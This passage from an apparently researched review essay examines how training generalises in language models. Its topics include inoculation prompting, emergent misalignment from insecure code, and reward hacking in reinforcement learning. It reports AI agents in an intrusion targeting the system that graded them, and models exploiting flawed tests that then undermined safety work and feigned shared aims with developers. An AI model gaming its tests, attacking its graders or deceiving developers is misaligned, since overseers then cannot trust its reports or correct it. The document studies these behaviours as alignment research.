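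The reversal suggests that adding more examples of good behaviour won't necessarily make that behaviour last. It is weaker evidence of a return to pretraining, because the later examples were negative or unsafe. Training on them taught the model to behave worse, which is different from the model reverting once training on good examples stops. A more direct test would have been to train on unrelated text and check whether the model's answers moved closer to those of its base version. Every stage of training also used example answers, so the result concerns how well imitation lasts and can't show whether reinforced responses are any easier to undo.

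### When a rule competes with a task

Later training may also reward something that conflicts with a rule the model has learned. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) opens with an incident from the summer of 2026, when about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined an intrusion into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their cybersecurity skills. Much of the agents' activity targeted the system that graded them. Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that the incident doesn't establish how the agents acquired this behaviour, and they study the general problem with a mathematical model.

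Consider an assistant that receives a request for a document. It can send the document and complete its task, or withhold it and observe a rule of conduct. Let p be how often people reward sending in such a situation, and let f be the share of the assistant's copies that send. In each round, one verdict applies to all copies. Every copy that took the rewarded action produces m new ones, and the others are discarded. The population grows by a factor of mf when the verdict favours sending and m(1 − f) when it doesn't, so its average logarithmic growth is

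log m + p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − f)

Apart from the log m term, this is the negative of the cross-entropy loss. Growth is therefore fastest when f equals p, as if the copies had been trained to predict the verdict.

When people reward sending in 80% of rounds and withholding in the rest, a population that sends 80% of the time grows fastest, although each copy is then rewarded in only 68% of rounds. A copy that always sent would be rewarded in 80% of rounds, but a population of such copies would die out the first time people rewarded withholding. This result depends on all copies receiving the same verdict in each round. If each copy were judged separately, the population would grow fastest by always sending. Selection by reward can therefore favour the same intermediate probabilities as prediction, but only under particular conditions. Brennan and colleagues stress that their result doesn't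 extend to every kind of selection.

They then compare setting f in advance with learning it from experience. One assistant might use fixed weights to balance the task's value against the rule's seriousness. If the task's value has any weight, a sufficiently urgent request will lead the assistant to send a document that nobody should ever share. Another assistant counts the verdicts for each situation. If it starts with no bias and k of n verdicts favoured sending, it sends with probability (k + 1)/(n + 2). This probability depends on what people have approved of, so raising the task's value doesn't change it.

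The effect of the counting assistant's experience among people, which Brennan and colleagues call socialization, lasts for a while when later training rewards only task completion. After 100 verdicts against sending, the assistant needs 100 contrary verdicts before it sends half the time, but its first violation will more likely than not come within 12 rounds. After 1,000 verdicts against sending, the two figures are 1,000 and 37. An assistant that moves 10% of the way towards each new verdict sends more than half the time within seven rounds, however long its earlier experience.

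Under both rules, more experience of good conduct never leaves either assistant worse off after the same contrary training. Among the models that Ji and colleagues trained, however, those given the largest number of positive examples ended up worst, so language models evidently store what they have learned in a less orderly way than counters do.

Brennan and colleagues also trained small neural networks whose only inputs were the value of the task and the seriousness of the rule. Some learned to predict which action people would reward, while others learned by policy gradient from the rewards for their own actions. In each group, one network kept training on its whole history and another trained only on the newest observation.

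The predicting network that revisited its history came close to the true frequencies. The rewarded networks moved towards always taking the action that was rewarded more often. The researchers then gave the networks tasks twice as valuable as any in training, in situations where people never approved of completing them. The two predicting networks completed them anyway 8% and 9% of the time, and the rewarded networks 69% and 83%. The rewarded networks had never done this when task values were within the training range.

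We would expect this contrast from the two accounts of the library story, since reinforced responses should stay firm in familiar situations and become erratic in others. But these are tiny networks with no pretraining and no drift penalty. Prediction wasn't a reliable safeguard either. When another predicting network received an extra input marking the situations where an absolute rule applied, it broke the rule 43% of the time in the same test.

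Memory mattered more for whether good conduct lasted. The next phase of training rewarded only completed tasks. After about 21 rounds per situation, the predicting network with access to its history broke the absolute rules 12% of the time, while the rewarded network that also had access still obeyed them. The predicting networks without access broke them more than 97% of the time after three or four rounds. In these experiments, a reinforced response lasted at least as well as a predicted one when the network kept rehearsing it.

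Brennan and colleagues propose, but haven't run, an experiment to test whether this holds for language models. Researchers would take a model with public weights and give it tasks that conflict with rules of conduct. In one phase, human judgements would determine which action is rewarded, and in the other, an automatic scorer would reward only completing the task. Some copies of the model would go through the human phase first and others the automatic one. The researchers would also vary the length of the phases, whether the model learns to predict the rewarded action or is rewarded for its own actions, and whether it keeps training on its earlier experience.

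The experiment would measure how the rate of violations changes as the task becomes more valuable, how much task-only training it takes to reverse good conduct, and how much human feedback it takes to restore it. Because every copy would start with the same pretraining, the experiment would not show what pretraining contributes. To find out, researchers could repeat it with models pretrained on different accounts of such conflicts, like those that Tice and colleagues trained.

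### Product design, drilled habits or a choice of character

Leibo and colleagues treat preference training as deliberate product design. In this view, a company decides how its assistant should behave, much as a hotel tells receptionists, who already know how to greet people, which greeting to use. This view fits the finding that a model's neutrality on immigration depended on which example conversations its trainers chose. It explains less about how the model behaves in situations that its designers never considered.

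Millière is more pessimistic. Developers commonly want an assistant to be helpful, honest and harmless, but these norms can conflict, and he argues that many successful attacks on chat models exploit such conflicts. He also argues that current methods reinforce "shallow behavioral dispositions" without giving models the ability to deliberate about norms. People can be manipulated too, but he draws on moral psychology to argue that they are generally more resilient, because they can override an intuitive response by considering which norm matters more in the situation. He holds that training recent models to reason at length hasn't solved the problem.

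This is close to the idea that a model silences the phone out of drilled habit. The robot scenes in *NormAct* give it some support, since models that were told the rule often still failed to balance it against their goal, even with no attacker trying to confuse them. The tiny rewarded networks also broke an absolute rule once the task became valuable enough, which is another example of a disposition that didn't extend far.

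Yet shallow post-training wouldn't show that a model's knowledge of norms is shallow. Ratings might add superficial habits to a model that had already learned a great deal about when people excuse a ringing phone. Millière describes base models as showing no particular disposition to refuse risky requests, and a base model given the title of a poison-making manual will indeed tend to continue the manual. But the base models in *Base LLMs refuse too* often refused when they continued a text as an assistant.

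That observation suggests another interpretation, in which preference training selects among characters the model learned to write in pretraining. A base model can continue a text as a considerate reader or a careless one, and ratings make one the default. The formula shows how this could work. Suppose a model writes each character half the time. The considerate reader silences her phone 90% of the time and returns her books on time 80% of the time. For the careless reader, the figures are 30% and 20%.

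If raters give silencing the phone a reward of 1 and β is 0.5, the considerate reader's share rises from 50% to 70%. If this new share carries over to stories about books, the rate of on-time returns rises from 50% to 62%, although nobody rated them. Rewarding one considerate act would then make another more likely, because pretraining had taught the model that the same people tend to do both.

Selection explains only part of the change in this example, however. The probability of silencing the phone rises from 60% to 92%, but the change of character alone would raise it only to 72%. The rest comes from making that response more likely in both characters, as the reinforcement account describes. The formula also applies to each prompt separately, so on its own it implies no change in stories about books. Any such change must come from how the network shares weights between prompts. The formula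 doesn't determine whether a network groups behaviours by character, by wording or by the act itself when it generalises.

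## Experiments that train the same behaviour under different stated expectations

Researchers can find out how a network groups behaviours by training two copies of it to give the same answers. One copy's prompts give no reason for the answers, while in the other copy's prompts the user asks for them and explains why. The researchers then compare how the two copies behave in situations unrelated to the training.

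Most experiments of this kind use imitation, which lets researchers keep the answers identical across prompts. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, so changing the prompt changes them too. But only reinforcement learning reinforces responses in the strict sense. The imitation experiments can therefore show that stated expectations affect how training generalises, but not that they do so in reinforcement learning.

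### Insecure code with and without a reason

Betley and colleagues introduced the comparison in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned chat models on coding requests answered with insecure code. The users had not asked for insecure code, and the answers did not warn them about it. The fine-tuned models then gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, such as how to make money quickly. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that it was most pronounced in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and 65% of the time when the questions resembled coding tasks.

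The original study had two control conditions. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure answers but changed the users' messages to ask for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as showing students on a security course what to avoid. Neither control produced broad misalignment. Betley and colleagues suggested that malice is a natural explanation when an assistant gives insecure code to an unsuspecting user, but is not needed to explain why it would write such code for a teacher.

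Strengthening the response alone can't produce this difference, because the assistant's answers were the same in both cases. However, the models learned those answers by imitation and had already been through post-training, so the experiment can't show whether they learned to distinguish the two situations in pretraining or from later ratings.

Dubiński and colleagues repeated the classroom condition with seven copies of GPT-4.1, asking each copy eight open questions 100 times. The copies gave almost no misaligned answers. When the researchers put the same questions inside a message about preparing class material, the rate rose to 7.1%, even though the message included a statement that the answer would contain no deliberate errors. Copies trained on secure code stayed near zero with either wording. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time with the classroom message. In GPT-4.1,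 at least, the purpose stated in training had partly confined the broad misconduct to prompts that resembled the training, so standard questions didn't reveal it.

### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

In October 2025, two teams turned the classroom idea into a training method, in separate papers with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025; Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025). Both teams trained by imitation. They added an instruction asking for the behaviour they didn't want to the training prompts, then removed it before testing.

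In their simplest example, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. After ordinary training, the model used both when answering unrelated questions. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", it later answered in English, though still often in capitals. They also trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The model still learned to write insecure code, but it showed almost none of the broad misconduct that otherwise follows from this training. A similar instruction that didn't mention the flaws in the code did not reduce this misconduct, and neither did a meaningless string of characters.

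A classroom request gives the assistant a respectable reason to write insecure code, while the instruction about malice describes the assistant as wicked, yet both limit the spread. Approval therefore can't explain why both work. If training selects among characters that the model can write, a better explanation is that both prompts already account for the bad answer, so the model's default character doesn't have to change. A member of Wichers and colleagues' project reached a similar view in an online discussion of *Inoculation prompting*. The original theory was that asking for the behaviour would keep the model obedient, but the commenter came to think that the instruction works by prompting the model to behave worse than the training examples, so that training doesn't strengthen a cheating character.

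Tan and colleagues also tested whether an expectation from earlier training could have this effect. They first taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer in capitals when the prompt said "You are Alice" and in Spanish when it said "You are Bob". They then trained it on Spanish answers in capitals, always with the prompt "You are Bob". The model learned to use capitals generally but adopted Spanish much more slowly, about as slowly as if the prompt had told it to speak Spanish. Only the first round of training had linked Bob to Spanish. Using Alice to prevent the spread of capitals worked less well, so such associations do not reliably stop a behaviour from spreading.

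Tan and colleagues suggest that a prompt of this kind leaves the model with less to learn. Raising a behaviour's probability p from 1% to 99% increases its log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), by 9.2. If the prompt has already raised p to 90%, training only has to increase the log-odds by 2.4. If the network stores part of every change in weights shared by all prompts, less of the behaviour would then carry over to conversations without the instruction. A reinforcement theorist can accept this explanation, because it depends only on how likely the response already was.

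Wichers and colleagues found some support for this explanation. Instructions that drew more of the unwanted behaviour from the untrained model usually prevented its spread better, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90 in four tests. The fifth test, which trained the base version of Qwen-2-7B on code that passed the one visible test case by hard-coding the answer, is a problem for the explanation. None of the four instructions made the base model cheat before training, so they can't have left it with less to learn. Yet they still reduced cheating afterwards, and with two of them the model ended up writing more correct solutions than it had before training on the cheating examples. Unrelated instructions worked much worse. Perhaps the model quickly learned to connect the cheating with the request for it.

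This is also a rare test of the method on a model that had not been through preference training. The base model treated the same code differently depending on whether the prompt asked for it. However, its pretraining text included material from earlier Qwen models, so this difference may not come entirely from ordinary human writing.

The method can be fragile. In an experiment on sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users' false claims, Wichers and colleagues found that "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". It is hard to see how the two sentences would lead the model to expect different things. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that models trained this way rarely correct the user, which requires more than suppressing agreement.

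### When a reward does the training

MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, ran the comparison with a real reward. They trained models on coding tasks from the AI company Anthropic's reinforcement learning, where a model could earn the reward by exploiting flaws in the tests instead of solving the problem. The models knew about these exploits from their prompts or from documents in their earlier training. After learning to cheat, they also cooperated with malicious users, undermined safety work and pretended to share their developers' aims.

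The researchers then described cheating as acceptable in the training prompt. The models still learned to cheat, but broad misconduct fell by 75 to 90%, according to Dubiński and colleagues. MacDiarmid and colleagues argue that cheating leads to other misconduct because models learn in pretraining to associate it with misalignment, and that the prompt interrupts this association. If they are right, the reward made cheating more common, and the text the models had learned to predict determined what else changed.

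Outsiders can't rerun the experiment on Anthropic's models and training tasks, so replications have used others. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found the same pattern with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They trained the model with a policy-gradient method on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, and hints in the prompt described the available exploits. In runs where the model learned to cheat, it was cheating nearly every time by the end. Its misconduct score, an average of ten measures, rose as it learned to cheat, but did not rise in runs where it never learned. When the prompt said that cheating counted as aligned behaviour in this case, the models cheated just as readily but scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

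Two other teams found much less spread. At the UK AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS models of two sizes each. The prompts described the exploits and asked the models not to use them. All four models learned to cheat under most settings, but even the most misaligned runs in this part of the study averaged only 4.0 to 6.4% across the tests of misconduct. Much of that misconduct came from one scenario, in which the model could betray a colleague to gain influence. Asking for the cheating didn't reduce misconduct, and a reader discussing the results pointed out that the most direct request coincided with the highest average rate. The researchers agreed that the low rates and wide error bars made this hard to interpret.

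Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b on a wider variety of tasks, without telling them about any exploits. The models found many exploits and used some in unfamiliar coding tasks, but their behaviour elsewhere hardly changed. Both models were capable of broad misalignment, since they developed it when trained to imitate insecure code. The researchers think the models had learned a collection of tricks from reward rather than a general disposition. This is close to what the reinforcement account predicts.

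They also tried the reverse of inoculation, with a prompt that called cheating evil and forbade it absolutely. On the expectation account, a model that cheats despite this prompt should learn that it is writing a thoroughly disobedient character. Cheating dipped briefly and then recovered, and misconduct elsewhere didn't increase. The test was limited because the researchers introduced the prohibition after the model had learned to cheat and continued for only about 50 steps. The model's reasoning never mentioned the prohibition, so it may have had little influence on how the model interpreted its own behaviour. Still, Golechha and colleagues' models also cheated despite instructions not to, without becoming very misaligned.

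Differences between models probably explain part of the disagreement, and differences in the information they had about cheating may also contribute. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that documents about the exploits might lead a model to treat "reward hacking" as a single trait, possibly that of a malicious character. A model that discovers each trick by itself might not connect them. But the models in Jose and Stastny's main comparison had only hints in the prompt and no such documents, and misconduct still spread. The rewarded experiments therefore show that stating what is acceptable can limit the spread of misconduct in models where reward causes it to spread.

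### The context as part of the stimulus

A reinforcement theorist can explain the inoculation results without mentioning expectations. If a lever delivers food only when a light is on, a rat learns to press it mainly when the light is on. Psychologists call this stimulus control. Similarly, a model trained to give bad answers after a certain instruction may learn to give them mainly after that instruction, and so give fewer of them when tested without it.

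Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, tested this reply by repeating seven earlier set-ups with irrelevant training prompts, such as the statement that Venus spins clockwise. In most set-ups, at least one irrelevant prompt also reduced a trait that the examples taught. Genuine inoculation prompts often suppressed traits that the researchers wanted to keep. Using many different wordings of the inoculation prompt mostly restored these traits, but often restored the unwanted ones too. If the model had responded only to the instruction's meaning, varying the wording should have made little difference.

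Riché and Warncke's evidence is limited because they ran each condition once, and because the irrelevant prompts made the traits spread more in the experiment with Spanish and capitals. They don't think stimulus control explains everything. They hold that when inoculation works well, it acts mainly on the trait the prompt describes.

Dubiński and colleagues showed that such control doesn't require a fixed training prompt. They trained on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations in one experiment, and on recipes that were harmful only when they contained fish in another. They compared the models' answers to ordinary questions with their answers to questions that shared a feature with the bad examples, such as a request to format the answer like code or a mention of the sea.

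| Training | Misaligned answers, ordinary questions | Misaligned answers, questions with a cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% insecure code | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o, 20% harmful fish recipes | 0% | 1.4 to 8.7% on three questions |

No prompt in these experiments stated what was acceptable. The models learned where bad answers occurred, which is consistent with both accounts, since a predictor should also learn to expect bad answers where it has seen them.

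The results fit the expectation account less well when a prompt means the opposite of the training prompt. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a small set of answers that fitted the biography of a notorious dictator, with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without that instruction, most copies rarely or never gave the dictator's name as their own, but with it they nearly always did. Many also gave his name when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters". A model that had learned what the instruction permits shouldn't respond this way. The result varied greatly between copies, and a different training instruction suppressed the persona more completely, so that only prompts very similar to that instruction brought it back.

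*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) found something similar with an invented token that marked the context for unwanted behaviour. Prompts that negated the token often brought the behaviour back, and so did prompts that replaced it with English synonyms. The synonym result is harder to explain as a response to the token itself, because those prompts didn't contain it.

Animals respond less to a stimulus the less it resembles the one used in training, and models show a comparable gradient. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts brought back more of a suppressed behaviour when they produced activations closer to those of the training prompt. Similarity between activations predicted this better than similarity between the texts alone. The gradient supports the reinforcement view, but how similar two prompts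 are depends on how the network represents them. If pretraining taught the network those representations, what it learned from prediction partly determines which prompts will bring back a trained response.

### What stimulus control leaves unexplained

Stimulus control is much better at explaining when the misconduct appears than what form it takes. When the sea was mentioned, the models trained on harmful fish recipes gave bad answers to unrelated questions rather than more recipes. Similarly, the models trained on insecure code expressed hostile opinions. Nothing in the training examples had strengthened those responses. A network must already link flawed code with hostile opinions before training on one can produce the other, and one way to describe that link is as a character who would do both.

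If the reply is right, any fixed prompt should also confine the behaviour about equally well. Riché and Warncke found that some irrelevant prompts did confine it, but Tan and colleagues' closely matched control did not. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* compared three models with 6.9 billion parameters, two of them pretrained in ways designed to improve their conduct. Strong inoculation reduced misaligned answers from about 7% to 0.2–0.3% in all three, and prompts that asked for the trait worked better than placebo prompts. Some of the protection remained even when the inoculation prompt was present at the test. If the prompt only triggered the learned response, restoring it should have removed the protection. But restoring the training prompt often brought the misconduct back in Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, so whether protection remains may depend on the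 set-up.

Dubiński and colleagues came close to testing how strong these cues are when a model learns from its own answers. They instructed GPT-4.1 to write false answers to trivia questions, then trained it on only the suitable ones, much as reinforcement learning strengthens the answers that receive a reward. With the training instruction present, the model then gave misaligned answers to other questions 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% for a copy trained on another model's answers. With harmless or opposite instructions, the model trained on its own answers gave no misaligned answers. Training on its own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1, but not Qwen3-32B. In an appendix, *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) repeats the experiment in which Qwen3-32B learns from GPT-4.1's answers. With a harmless instruction, only 3 of 721 answers were misaligned, too few to conclude much about such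 cues.

Reasoning also reduced the effect. After learning from another model's answers without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 18.4% of the time under the training instruction, compared with 3.1% when the examples included reasoning about the instruction. These results may help explain why describing cheating as acceptable worked so well for MacDiarmid and colleagues, whose models wrote their own answers and reasoned before answering. Mallen, who worked on Wichers and colleagues' experiments, also notes that general permission to cheat was enough in Anthropic's reinforcement learning, whereas imitation required instructions that described the misbehaviour quite specifically.

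### Teaching the expectation before the reward

Researchers can get around stimulus control by keeping the reward training the same and changing what the model reads beforehand. Jose and Stastny used about 19,000 invented documents in which models that cheat on coding tasks prefer to judge actions by their consequences. They trained Llama to predict the documents, then rewarded it for cheating on the coding problems. Afterwards, it justified its ethical choices by their consequences much more often than before. Neither the documents alone nor the reward alone had this effect.

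The reward never concerned ethical questions, and the difference can't be due to an instruction that was in the training prompt but not in the test. The model had learned from text that two traits go together, and strengthening one brought out the other. According to the expectation account, pretraining does this on a much larger scale, although here Llama was trained on the documents after its post-training.

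Their main experiment failed, however. They trained the same model on about 56,000 documents, roughly 200 million tokens, that presented cheating as a helpful way for developers to find faults in their tests. The model then described cheating favourably, defended that view in debates and approved of its own cheating answers. But after it learned to cheat through reward training, it became more misaligned than a model that hadn't been trained on the documents. The combined misconduct scores were 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs without the documents. Part of the increase appeared before the reward training, mostly in one test, but leaving that test out didn't change the overall result.

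Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents could create a new association but not override an old one, which pretraining had presumably built from far more text. The documents may also have strengthened the old association by often mentioning cheating and misalignment together. In both explanations, pretraining plays a large part in how rewards generalise, but they didn't measure the original association and tested only one model. The experiment does show that a model's statements about a behaviour can be a poor guide to what rewarding that behaviour will teach, because Llama's answers described cheating as compatible with good conduct, yet its conduct got worse when it learned to cheat.
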